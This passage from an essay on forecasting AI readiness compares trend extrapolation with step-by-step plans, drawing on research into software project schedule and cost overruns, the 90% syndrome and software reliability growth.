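Outsiders who imagine the steps of a task may need a smaller correction than insiders do. Some of the observers in the experiment saw only the participant's own plan, with no record of past lateness, and still predicted 8.0 days, so reading an optimistic plan didn't make them optimistic. Part of the bias therefore seems to come from owning the task and not just from thinking in steps, contrary to Kokotajlo's simple version. But the observers were judging somebody else's plan, whereas an AI forecaster usually writes the scenario and may grow fond of it.

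### A trend in scores and a trend in readiness

Kokotajlo's solar example works partly because solar capacity is the thing people want, and every panel counted can already produce power. AI forecasters more often plot benchmark scores or the length of task a model can complete, which are not the product people want to use. Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not establish when the system will be ready to use.

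Around the time of the dialogue, Cotra funded new tests of AI agents, with tasks that take experts between fifteen minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to master them in two to three years. A little over a year later, she reported that agents were on track to do it in one to one and a half years. She had also expected that by then she could buy an agent that booked flights and reserved restaurants well enough for her to use, but she couldn't. Her benchmark forecast was too slow and her product forecast was too fast, so no single multiplier could have fixed both.

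Karpathy gave an older example in his interview with Patel. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that radiology would stop being a job. Computer vision did become very good at recognizing what radiologists look for in images, but the profession was still growing in October 2025. Karpathy called radiology a messy job with many parts, including dealing with patients. Someone who had extended the trend in image recognition could have predicted the technical progress correctly and still misjudged its effect on radiologists' jobs.

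When Patel asked which measure would best track progress toward fully general AI, Karpathy was tempted to reject the question. He preferred to define such AI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. That definition is closer to readiness than a test score is, but progress toward it is much harder to plot as a curve that can be extrapolated.

Kokotajlo told Cotra that products were slow because it takes time to fix remaining problems and find a market, not because the systems were incapable. On that account, slow products don't undermine the trend forecast. But a forecast of readiness must then also include the time from the score to the product, which the forecaster has to estimate some other way. If they do this by imagining the steps, Kokotajlo's own rule would require correcting that estimate. He expected this stage to be short anyway, partly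 because AI would do much of the finishing work.

Trends can also slow. Cotra thought labs had been able to grow quickly because their early training runs cost so little, and that a single run would cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. Further growth would then require building new data centers and chip factories, which takes longer than getting a bigger budget approved. This is a good reason to forecast slower growth after a certain date, but it is unrelated to the planning fallacy. The size of the slowdown depends on how fast people can build factories, not on how late software projects usually are.

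### Driving as an unusual job

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the other argument in July 2023, after losing a series of bets on how soon driverless taxis would spread. He thought some people were reading too much into one example when they concluded from driverless cars that reliability would hold back AI everywhere. Even among human jobs, driving is known for demanding constant vigilance. Most minutes behind the wheel are easy, and the most important thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones.

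Software engineers, by contrast, write tests and think about their code before anyone uses it, so they don't have to make a long string of snap judgments that they can't check. Christiano thought that when exceptional moments matter in such a job, it's usually because they offer an opportunity, not because a mistake would be a disaster.

Checking can make an AI agent's code much more reliable without any improvement in the model. As a rough example, suppose an agent writes correct code on 90% of its attempts. Its tests catch 95% of the faulty attempts and never reject a correct one, and it tries again whenever a test fails. Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 are correct, 95 are faulty and caught, and 5 are faulty and get through. The agent delivers 905 pieces of code, of which about 0.55% are faulty, so its reliability rises from one nine (90%) to more than two (99%).

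Suppose a driving system makes 1,000 decisions on a trip, gets each one right 99.9% of the time and can't undo any of them. Its chance of finishing the trip without a mistake is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The system is still far from ready, even though it is a hundred times less likely than the coding agent to get any one attempt wrong.

Kokotajlo said something similar about AI agents in general. He thought the way forward was for them to notice and recover from their errors rather than stop making them. Cotra agreed, and said the disagreement was over whether this would take four years or longer.

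Christiano conceded that there is a large gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and called it one of the most important lessons of driverless cars. He said the gap is much bigger than an outsider would guess from academic benchmarks, and he expected it to appear throughout machine learning. He had underestimated it for cars, and had made similar mistakes about other systems before he spent years working in the field. He therefore expected a real delay in most applications, but he was very uncertain about its length and did not assume it would be as long as it was for cars.

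He also noticed that insiders in the two fields disagreed with him in opposite directions. People who worked on driverless cars had told him he was too optimistic. But he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts, and the AI researchers he most respected thought that was too low. The planning fallacy could explain the AI researchers' optimism, since they were forecasting their own work, but not why the people building the cars were more cautious than an outsider.

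### Which jobs allow checking

Karpathy agreed that failures in many tasks and industries may not be as serious as they are in driving. But he uses software as one of his main examples of a job like driving, whereas Christiano uses it as his main example of a job that is different.

Christiano and Karpathy seem to have different mistakes in mind. A test will probably catch a change that breaks the login button, but a change that lets strangers read the customer database may pass every test, because everything still works. Suppose an agent introduces a security hole like this in one change out of a hundred, and reviewers catch a fifth of them. Eight changes in every thousand then reach customers with a hole. Trying again doesn't help, because nobody knows anything is wrong. Christiano's argument holds for the first kind of mistake and Karpathy's for the second, and a company that runs a large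 database has to worry about both.

Karpathy expected call centers to be among the easier jobs to automate. The work is digital, the calls are similar, and handling them doesn't require much knowledge of the rest of the company. Even there, he expected AI to take about 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, each of whom would supervise several AI systems. He would also wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, in case companies rehired some of their staff. A single readiness date doesn't describe a job like this very well, since AI could be ready to handle the routine calls years before the difficult ones.

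How easily people can check an agent's work also depends on their tools. Programmers already have software that shows which lines an agent changed, so they can review changes quickly. Karpathy pointed out that nothing comparable existed for slides. If an agent rearranges a presentation, a person has to look through the whole thing, at least until somebody builds a similar tool. For many kinds of office work, then, the finishing work includes building tools for checking.

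Some jobs have also been hard to automate even though the work is easy to check and retry. Patel told Karpathy that Andy Matuschak had tried to get language models to write good flashcards for studying by giving them examples, training them further and letting them look things up. A bad flashcard harms nobody, and Matuschak could read each one in seconds and ask for another. As of October 2025, he still hadn't got cards he was happy with. Retries that help an agent that is right nine times out of ten do very little for one that is almost never right.

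## How late software projects run

Forecasters on both sides accept that software projects tend to finish late, but how much to adjust a schedule depends on how late they usually are. If a typical project takes 20% longer than planned, doubling every schedule allows for much more delay than usually happens.

Researchers have cost figures for thousands of projects but schedule data for far fewer, and cost and schedule overruns follow quite different patterns.

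### The typical project

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys from 1984 to 2002. They concluded that 60% to 80% of projects went over budget or schedule, and that the average project needed 30% to 40% more money or effort than planned. Only one survey measured the size of schedule overruns. Its researchers interviewed managers about 72 projects; 65% had finished late and 4% early, and the schedule overrun was 22%. Researchers took no steps to ensure a random sample in any of the surveys, and managers may have played down how badly their own projects had gone.

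*What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reports an average cost and effort overrun of about 30%, with little change since the 1980s. Programmers' tools got much better over those thirty years, but a tool that halves the work also encourages managers to halve the estimate, which leaves the percentage overrun unchanged.

Large government projects run late by a similar amount. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average initial budget of $130 million, using freedom of information requests, auditors' reports and the organizations' own documents. The typical project finished on budget but took 24% longer than planned. At that rate, a three-year project would finish almost nine months late.

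The consultancy McKinsey and Oxford Global Projects analyzed a larger set of more than 6,000 projects completed between 2001 and 2017. According to McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, 47% finished on time and the average delay was 46%. The article is inconsistent about whether that average covers all projects or only those that missed their targets. If it covers only the late projects, and the rest finished exactly on schedule, the average over all of them is about 24%. Eight in ten public projects were late, compared with just over half of private ones.

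Little found much longer delays in a well-known study of 106 projects at one software company, Landmark Graphics. The projects took on average twice as long as first estimated, and the worst overran by close to 700%, taking nearly eight times the estimate. The ratios of actual to estimated time followed a *lognormal* distribution, in which a project is as likely to take double the median time as half of it. Little's average is the strongest support in these records for doubling an estimate, but it comes from one company, and a few very late projects can raise an average a lot.

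### The Standish figures

The most famous overrun figure is even higher. In 1994 the Standish Group, a research firm, reported that the average cost overrun of troubled projects was 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, couldn't find a definition of this measure. Standish had described it in three incompatible ways. One was that projects cost 189% of their original estimates, which is an overrun of only 89%. Of 50 web documents they checked that cited the result, half treated it as a 189% overrun and half as an 89% overrun.

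Standish had also asked IT executives to "share failure stories", which probably skewed its sample toward unusually bad projects. Its questionnaire apparently had no way to record a project that came in under budget. In later surveys, its average overrun fell to 142%, 69%, 45% and then 43% in 2002, close to what other researchers had been finding. Jørgensen and Moløkken suspected that the average fell because Standish's samples had become more representative. When they asked how it chose its projects, Standish declined to explain, saying that would be like giving away its business for free.

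Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, told InfoQ, a news site for software developers, that the drop from 189% to 142% had worried him and his colleagues too, and that they left the 1996 survey unpublished while they investigated. To explain the drop, he pointed to changes in software development in the mid-1990s. He may be partly right, because the share of projects that failed rose from 31% to 40% over the same two years. If managers had started cancelling their worst projects sooner, the remaining projects would have looked better. But without a definition or a description of the sample, the 189% figure is not a sound basis for correcting a forecast.

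### Which estimate, and which projects

An overrun ratio also depends on which estimate a researcher divides by. The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) reanalyzes the Landmark records, which contain 882 estimates for 121 completed projects, about seven each. If a team plans for ten months, revises the plan to fifteen and finishes in eighteen, its overrun ratio is 1.8 against the first plan and 1.2 against the second.

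Later estimates look more accurate partly because nobody can sensibly estimate a total shorter than the time already spent. If a project is going to take 20 months, a manager asked in month 16 has to say at least 16, so the ratio of actual to estimated time can't be higher than 1.25 even if the manager has learned nothing. By another measure, the uncertainty in Landmark's estimates hardly shrank as the projects went on.

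People also mean different things by an estimate. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found in *Software Effort Estimation Terminology* that textbooks and research papers often don't say whether an "effort estimate" is the most likely effort, the planned effort or the budget. In *How to identify risky IT projects*, Jørgensen describes a survey that asked people what they had meant by the estimates they had just made. Of the respondents, 37% meant the effort needed if little or nothing went wrong, 27% meant the most likely effort, and only 5% meant the effort they were as likely to exceed as not.

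If a programmer estimates six months assuming no problems and takes nine, the ratio of 1.5 mostly measures the delay from ordinary problems. Someone who forecasts a median date for AI has, at least in principle, already allowed for those problems, so multiplying the forecast by 1.5 would count them twice.

Some estimates are low because of what the client wants to hear. In one of Jørgensen's experiments, developers estimated the work for the same specification, some after seeing a customer's estimate. The experimenters told them that the customer knew very little about the work and that they should ignore the number. Developers who saw 1,000 hours estimated 555 on average, those who saw 50 estimated 99, and those who saw no number estimated 456.

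Competition makes this worse, because clients tend to pick the lowest bid. Suppose five firms bid for a ten-month job, with honest estimates ranging from eight months to twelve. The client picks the firm that said eight, and the project runs 25% over even though the firms were right on average. Jørgensen found no general tendency to underestimate where price competition was weaker, such as when companies wrote software for themselves. AI forecasters aren't bidding for work, so a multiplier taken from contract software probably includes some delay that doesn't apply to their forecasts.

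Leaving out cancelled projects distorts the figures in the other direction. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a British project to change how post offices paid benefits to 17 million people. The government awarded the contract in May 1996, and by the end of the year the managers had extended software development from seven months to twelve. When the government abandoned the project in May 1999, the software was still unfinished and the project was expected to go live three years late. A study of completed projects would leave it out, and a study that measured from the revised plan would have understated the delay even if the project had finished.

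Jørgensen says that 10% to 20% of IT projects are never finished or bring their clients little or no benefit. For a company waiting for a particular system, a cancelled project is worse than a late one. A cancellation matters less to someone forecasting when *anyone* will have a dependable AI agent, because another lab may build one.

### Cost overruns and the fat tail

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the best source on the rare disasters. It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from American government agencies and half from private sources, with estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured each project against its final business case, which usually gave a most likely cost with little allowance for problems. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share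 data. They suspect that firms that keep good records also manage projects better, in which case overruns outside the sample are worse.

The median project came in on budget, but projects cost 1.8 times their budgets on average. The worst overrun was on a job to customize workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

A median of 1.0 is less reassuring than it sounds. The Shape of Code notes that managers who realize they have asked for too much money have a reason to keep it in case something else goes wrong. Some projects also come in under budget because their budgets are cut. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half of all public-sector projects in the previous four years had their budgets cut, by an average of 75%. A project that spends a quarter of its original budget has a ratio of 0.25, even if it delivers very little.

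The 2022 paper also reported that 26.5% of projects were in the tail, meaning they cost more than twice their estimates. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explained in *Author's clarification* that this was a share of only the projects that went over budget. Of the 4,677 projects, 1,870 exceeded their estimates and 495 cost more than double, so about 11% of all projects cost more than twice their estimates.

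Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a *power law* to these extreme projects. In a power law, each time the overrun ratio doubles, the share of projects that reach it falls by the same factor. They reported an exponent of 2.3 for costs above twice the estimate. That exponent describes how common each ratio is, and the exponent for the share of projects *exceeding* a ratio is one lower, or 1.3. Among projects that exceed twice their estimates, the share that exceed a higher ratio *x* is therefore (*x*/2)^−1.3.

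By that formula, about 41% of the projects that double their budgets reach four times the estimate, and about 12% reach ten times, or about 1.3% of all projects. The real figure is probably a bit higher, since more projects exceeded ten times their estimate than the formula predicts. If overruns followed a bell curve, such projects would be almost impossible.

### How much longer a late project takes

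Extreme delays are much less common. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedules for 962 projects and fitted a power law with an exponent of 3.3 to the ratio of actual to estimated time, starting from a ratio of 1.08. Under this fit, the share of projects at least 8% late whose ratio exceeds *x* is (*x*/1.08)^−2.3. About 24% of these projects take more than twice the estimated time, 9% to 10% more than three times, and 3% more than five times. Half take less than 1.46 times the estimate.

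In the tail, 41% of projects that reach a given cost ratio go on to double it, but only 20% of those that reach a given schedule ratio do. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found a similar contrast in the 18% of projects that went more than 25% over budget, which typically cost 130% more than planned but took only 41% longer. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found that the worst sixth of an earlier sample of 1,471 projects had average cost overruns of 200% and schedule overruns of almost 70%. These samples probably overlap with the 2022 one, so they aren't really independent confirmation. Nuclear projects show the same pattern, though. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) collected their overruns and found that a fifth had schedule overruns above 100% and a fifth had cost overruns above 200% to 300%.

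The schedule formula also gives the expected time remaining on a late project. Of the projects that have passed a ratio *x*, the share that will pass a higher ratio *y* is (*y*/*x*)^−2.3. The average final ratio of those projects is *x* × 2.3/1.3, or about 1.77*x*, so a project already at *x* has on average another 0.77*x* to go. The table shows the results for a project planned to take ten months.

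| Month reached without finishing | Share of late projects that get this far | Even chance of finishing within | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 4 months | 9 months |
| 15 | 47% | 5 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 24% | 7 months | 15 months |
| 30 | 10% | 11 months | 23 months |

By this formula, the average time to completion grows as a project gets later, whereas Hartree remarked that it tends to become constant. A project ten months late has a longer average wait ahead of it than one two months late. This can happen even if the work doesn't expand, because the easier projects have already finished by month 20 and the ones still running are mostly the bad ones. The table doesn't apply to a project known to have only one small bug left.

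The far end of the table is also uncertain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues showed that their schedules were consistent with a power law, but reported a comparison with a lognormal curve only for costs. Little's schedules looked lognormal, and under a lognormal curve the expected wait also grows eventually, but more slowly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also didn't give the share of the 962 projects that were at least 8% late, so the percentages in the table apply only to projects at least that late.

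McKinsey's figures can roughly fill that gap. The formula implies an average ratio of about 1.9 among late projects. If 53% of projects are late by that much on average and the rest finish on time, the average ratio for all projects is about 1.48, or a 48% delay. This is close to McKinsey's 46%, which suggests that McKinsey averaged over all projects.

For AI, the date that matters is often when the first of several labs succeeds. Suppose three labs each have a 24% chance of taking more than twice as long as planned. If their delays are independent, the chance that all three take that long is about 1.4%. The real chance is higher because the labs use similar methods and could all run into the same research problem. But a forecaster who applies one project's chance of a very long delay to the whole industry will still overstate the risk.

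### Adding up typical durations

Fat tails also make step-by-step forecasts too short, even when the forecaster has no optimistic bias. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019) models the ratio of actual to estimated time as lognormal with a median of 1.0. In its example, a project is as likely to take 7.4 times the estimate as to finish in 14% of it. For a ten-month estimate, that means 74 months or a little over one month, an average of almost 38 months.

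The same essay points out that, unlike means, medians don't add. Suppose a forecaster lists ten sequential steps, each with a median of one year and a mean of 1.3 years. The medians sum to ten years, but the expected total is thirteen. Even if the median for every step is right, a ten-year forecast will probably be too early.

Jørgensen gives a real example of this, a project in which the team overestimated more than half of the tasks but underestimated the total cost by 15%, because a few tasks went far over their estimates. This is a reason to lengthen step-by-step forecasts even without the planning fallacy. It applies to outside observers as much as to the people doing the work, but not to trend forecasts, which don't add up task durations. It therefore supports Kokotajlo's distinction between plans and trends, though not his explanation for it.

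### Whether long projects overrun by more

A multiplier makes sense only if the overrun ratio stays about the same, or rises, as projects get longer. If the ratio falls, adding a fixed amount of time may work better.

The evidence leans toward a multiplier. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in cost overruns between short, medium and long projects. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each additional year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk, so in their sample the ratio rose with length. McKinsey also found that public projects with longer planned durations had larger cost overruns, but among private projects, longer ones had, if anything, smaller overruns. The older surveys also had conflicting results. In a Dutch survey, 55% of very large projects overran by more than 10%, compared with 28% of all projects. The survey of 72 projects found overruns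 equally likely at every size.

Almost all of this concerns cost, and the comparisons can mislead if researchers sort projects by how long they actually took, since late projects may then end up in the long group because they were late. McKinsey avoided this problem by using planned duration, but the other two papers don't specify which they used.

The projects were also much shorter than the periods many AI forecasts cover. McKinsey's public projects took 3.9 years on average and its private ones 2.4. It is reasonable to apply a multiplier from these projects to a four-year forecast, but applying it to Erdil's forty years assumes that the pattern holds over periods at least ten times as long. Nobody has records of forty-year software projects to test that assumption.

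### Linked components

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme cost overruns happen because parts of a system depend on each other. When a company changes the format of its customer database, for example, it may also have to change the billing program, and then the reports that use the billing data. The researchers compare this chain of changes to a forest fire, which spreads far only if the trees are close together.

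They tested the idea with a computer simulation. Each simulated project had 300 components that cost one unit each. About half had no links to other components, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. The program picked a component at random and raised its cost by between 0.1 and 280 units, with every amount equally likely. The same overrun then spread to the components linked to the first one, and then to any linked to those. They ran the simulation 5,000 times and divided each total cost by the planned 300 units.

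A bad component with no links can't do much damage to the whole project. An overrun of 140 units, the middle of the range, brings the total to 440, a ratio of about 1.5, and the largest possible overrun leaves the ratio just under 2. If the same 140-unit overrun occurs in the component with 75 links, the ratio passes 36, even if the problem spreads no further. A few highly connected components are therefore enough to make a moderate overrun disastrous for the project.

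The simulated overruns followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data. But the simulated power law started at a ratio of 28.7, while the real one started at 2.0, so the simulation doesn't explain more ordinary overruns, where a project costs three or five times its budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also took the 280 from the worst overrun in their own data, and they assumed for simplicity that a problem costs the same in every component it reaches. In the simulation, nobody notices a problem and stops it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism on real projects.

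Linked components could also explain why schedules have a thinner tail than costs, although the simulation didn't cover schedules. If a problem spreads to 75 components, a company has to pay for all 75 repairs. But several teams can work on them at once, so the delay depends less on the number of repairs than on the longest series that must be done in order.

### Projects that seem unlike any other

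IT seems to be unusually prone to extreme cost overruns. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types of project and finds that IT has the fattest tail. It is the only type with a tail index of 1 or less, which in theory means that the average overrun is infinite. In practice, the average keeps rising as researchers add more projects, because they eventually find one that is worse than all the others.

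This index uses a different convention from the 2022 exponents and is roughly one lower. On this scale, the 2022 cost exponent of 2.3 becomes about 1.3. The average is finite when the index is above 1, so the 2025 result is more alarming than the main 2022 one. The schedule exponent of 3.3 becomes about 2.3, well above 1. The finding that IT overruns are infinite on average is about costs, so it doesn't show that AI dates are unpredictable.

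Projects tend to go further over budget when their managers think they are unique. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. For each additional point, the cost overrun was 5 percentage points higher on average. Of the projects rated 10, 37% went more than 75% over budget.

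They then searched a database of 6,219 other projects for ones similar to the 59 rated 7 or higher. They found a precedent for every one, in the same organization or at least the same industry. One manager had given a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse program that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places, explaining that no one had used it in the Czech Republic before.

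Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because managers who believe it don't try to learn from other projects. That is plausible, but managers may also be more inclined to call a project unique when it is already in trouble. Either way, the result supports the reply to Brooks's reader that people who say "this time is different" deserve suspicion. An AI developer's claim to be different is therefore something of a warning sign, although a new kind of AI is very unlike a standard warehouse program.

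Flyvbjerg and colleagues also use a loose test for a precedent. When someone at a conference said that mobile texting had been unique, others named the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine as forerunners, and the researchers agreed. If the telegraph counts as a precedent for texting, almost anything has a precedent, and the forecast depends on which precedent you choose.

They also describe a more modest use of imperfect precedents. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear plants, which no country had yet done on that scale. The official proposed taking the overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum and raising the estimate as more information came in. Someone forecasting AI with a step-by-step plan could do the same with ordinary software, starting by adding its typical overrun of 20% to 25%. This works only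 if an AI system is at least as hard to finish as ordinary software.

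## Why finishing takes long and what each added nine costs

Most project records give only the total delay, not when in the project it happened, so we can't tell from them whether the last stretch is slow. It can seem slow because the remaining work goes more slowly, or because the team was never as far along as it thought. Forecasters should care about the difference because better progress reports would correct a mistaken belief about how much work is left, but wouldn't make a system that fails one time in ten more reliable.

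### Work that only looks finished

*Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes the *90% syndrome*, in which a project reaches about 90% completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. A senior manager at one company told Ford and Sterman that its products took two and a quarter times as long as projected on average. The times varied so much, the manager said, that the company could predict a finish only "plus or minus a project".

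The simplest explanation is that a team working at a steady pace uses one bad estimate both to set its deadline and to measure its progress. Say a job planned for ten months will really take eighteen, and the team measures progress by how much of the schedule it has used. After nine months it reports that it is 90% done. It is actually half done, and the last "10%" takes another nine months, exactly as in Cargill's ninety-ninety rule.

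Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, simulated a NASA software project and reached a similar explanation. In the simulation, the syndrome arose because managers underestimated the work and couldn't see how much of it was done. According to the summary of Abdel-Hamid's later book with Stuart Madnick in *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model* (Neimeier, 1994), people generally don't know a software project's real progress until it is about 80% complete, when testers have checked the parts and put them together.

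The System Dynamics Society's *Hughes Aircraft* describes an extreme case at that company. The senior manager of an aerospace program said it had been estimated to be 70% complete, and that after 1,000 engineers had worked on it for another year, it still seemed to be 70% complete. The engineers presumably made some progress that year, so the first estimate was probably much too high.

### A project with a 30% error rate

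Much of the work that managers can't see is rework. In Ford and Sterman's model, each finished piece of work must pass a check before it counts as done and moves on to the next team. If it fails, the people who made it have to agree on a fix, redo it and submit it again. The checks miss some errors, so some faulty work counts as done until a later team finds the problem, by which time other work may depend on it.

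Imagine a program with 1,000 small tasks. The team completes 100 tasks a month, including any it redoes, and gets 30% of them wrong. It finds errors only when it tests the whole program, which takes a month however few tasks have changed. The plan allows ten months for writing the program and one for testing it.

| Round | Tasks written or redone | Testing ends in about month | Tasks found to be wrong |
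|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 11 | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 15 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 | 0 or 1 |

Ten months into an eleven-month schedule, every task looks finished, so the team reports that the project is 91% complete and on schedule. But 300 tasks are wrong. There is about an even chance that the sixth test finds nothing, and even then the project takes about 20 months.

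Some of this delay comes from misjudged progress and some from a real slowdown. Nobody planned for the 427 tasks the team has to redo, which take a little over four months at its usual pace. The other five extra months go to repeated tests, which are slow. The last round takes a month to check two changed tasks. Hiring more programmers would speed up the rewriting but not the tests. Cutting each test to a week would end the project around month 16.

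A 30% error rate is plausible. Ford and Sterman's simulated chip project needed 55% more work than its original scope, as a constant error rate of about 35% would produce. The rate can also rise during a project. *Modeling Agile Development* (Chichakly, 2007) points out that programmers test new code against existing code, so hidden errors in the old code cause more errors in the new.

Managers can save time by starting later stages before earlier ones are finished, but people then build more work on errors nobody has found yet. In Ford and Sterman's simulation, 50% more overlap cut the project's duration by 22% but raised the errors left in the finished product from 5% to 6.7% of the work. So a company can release a product sooner by leaving more of the finishing work until after customers have it. Ford and Sterman add in a companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (2003), that employees often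 hide the need for rework from managers and colleagues, which makes the syndrome worse.

### Measurements of the last stretch

Ford and Sterman followed two chip projects at a leading semiconductor company. Managers planned 39 weeks for the one they call Python, and it was 73% complete at that deadline. Progress then slowed from 1.8% of the project a week to 0.9%, and the team finished in week 69. The other, Rattlesnake, had a 34-week plan and seemed to be 79% complete at the deadline. Tests of the first prototype then revealed major problems, tests of the second revealed more, and the team finished in week 81.

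Python's pace therefore halved after the deadline, and Rattlesnake's fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. The ninety-ninety rule, taken literally, implies a fall to a ninth. These projects were probably worse than average, because Ford and Sterman used them to illustrate the syndrome. Both projects developed chips rather than software, although much of the design work on Python was writing code.

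Python's plan assumed little or no rework, even though experienced managers expect some. Ford and Sterman explain that companies often make managers plan this way, believing that ambitious targets keep people motivated. An outsider forecasting AI has no staff to motivate, so this part of the overrun shouldn't affect the forecast.

Evidence on how much effort goes into finishing software is also weak. The consultant Capers Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, estimates that the industry spends about half its development and maintenance money on finding and fixing bugs. But programmers fix bugs from the first week of a project until years after release, so his estimate doesn't show how much of the schedule finishing takes. To test the ninety-ninety rule properly, we would need the dates on which many teams wrote each part of their code. Two chip projects and Jones's estimate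 suggest that finishing is often slower than the earlier work, but they can't support any particular percentage.

Misreported progress matters less for AI forecasts than for project plans, because a forecaster can run an AI system on 1,000 tasks and count the failures instead of relying on a manager's opinion of how finished it is. But that count doesn't show how much work it will take to reduce the failures.

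### Faults that almost never appear

In the early 1980s, Ed Adams of IBM studied the faults in nine large software systems over many years of use. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Software Metrics Programs*, about 34% of the known faults in each system caused a failure less than once every 5,000 years on average. A single customer would almost certainly never encounter one of these faults, which came to light only because thousands of customers ran the same software. Fewer than 2% of the faults caused failures more often than once every five years, but these caused most of the trouble.

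Suppose a program has 100 faults. Two each cause a failure once a year, and the other 98 each cause one every thousand years, so the program fails about 2.1 times a year. Fixing the two common faults reduces that to about 0.1, an improvement of more than one nine from two repairs. After that, fixing one rare fault reduces the failure rate by about 1%. The next nine requires 88 more repairs, and it would take around 2,300 years of use for that many rare faults to cause failures, or about three months with 10,000 customers.

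A bug count is a poor measure of how close a system is to being ready. In one large telecommunications system, according to Queen Mary University of London, about 80% of the faults that testers found before release were in parts of the program that gave customers no trouble afterwards.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, analyzes an experiment in which the common faults ran out more gradually. Experimenters repeatedly ran small programs and removed bugs as they appeared. In one program, five repairs cut the chance of failure on a given input from 98% to about 0.08%. That is roughly three nines, or 1.6 repairs per nine. But each new bug took more testing to find. When the program failed on about one input in ten, the next failure appeared after about ten inputs. By the end, it took about 1,300.

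So each added nine required about the same number of repairs but ten times as much testing as the one before. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to the standard for aircraft control software, which they took to be one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. To meet it, the engineers would have to remove only 23 bugs in total, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

### A reliability growth model

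A *reliability growth model* predicts how a program's failure rate falls as people use the program and fix the faults they find. Many of these models have a poor record. *Software reliability*, a report on repeated-run experiments, concludes that failure rates vary so much from one fault to another that many popular models can't be right.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, avoid this problem by calculating only the worst case. If a program starts with *N* faults and people have used it for a total time *t*, its expected failure rate is at most

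*N* / (*e* × *t*), where *e* is about 2.718.

A fault that causes failures at a rate *r* has a probability of *e*^(−*rt*) of staying hidden for a time *t*, so after that time it contributes *r* × *e*^(−*rt*) to the failure rate on average. This contribution is small if *r* is large, because someone has probably found and fixed the fault already, and also if *r* is small, because the fault rarely causes failures. It is largest at *r* = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(*e* × *t*), so *N* faults can contribute at most *N* times that.

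A program that starts with 100 faults and has run for 1,000 hours should therefore fail no more than once every 27 hours on average. After 10,000 hours it should fail no more than once every 272 hours. Under this bound, total use has to grow tenfold for each added nine.

The formula assumes that the way people use the program doesn't change, and that engineers immediately fix every fault that appears without creating new ones. Bishop and Bloomfield checked it against several sets of records and found that it held up fairly well over long periods, though the real systems were sometimes more than ten times as reliable as its bound. One telephone switching system became less reliable again after a lot of use, apparently because engineers were installing it at new sites where people used it differently. AI developers face a similar risk if customers keep finding new uses for their systems.

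The other difficulty is knowing *N*. The Shape of Code (2018) argues that the dates on which people first found each fault contain too little information to estimate how many remain. Estimating reliability from facts about how a program was developed isn't much safer. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that recommends no such method, because none of the available ones gave results that deserved confidence.

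In practice, adding a nine can take even more testing than the bound suggests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the average time to the next failure rose only from 289 to 1,054. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about 79 times as much testing. Littlewood and Strigini chose the example to illustrate diminishing returns, though they say they have consistently seen the same pattern elsewhere. The pattern can't continue forever if Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions hold, because a program with a limited number of faults eventually has to improve at least as fast as the bound.

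### Showing that a system is reliable

A company also has to spend time and money showing that its system has reached the required reliability. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, its chance of completing *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. A company that sees 3,000 successes in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in *N* takes about 3*N* tasks with no failures.

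| Reliability to show | Tasks needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 30 |
| 99% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 |

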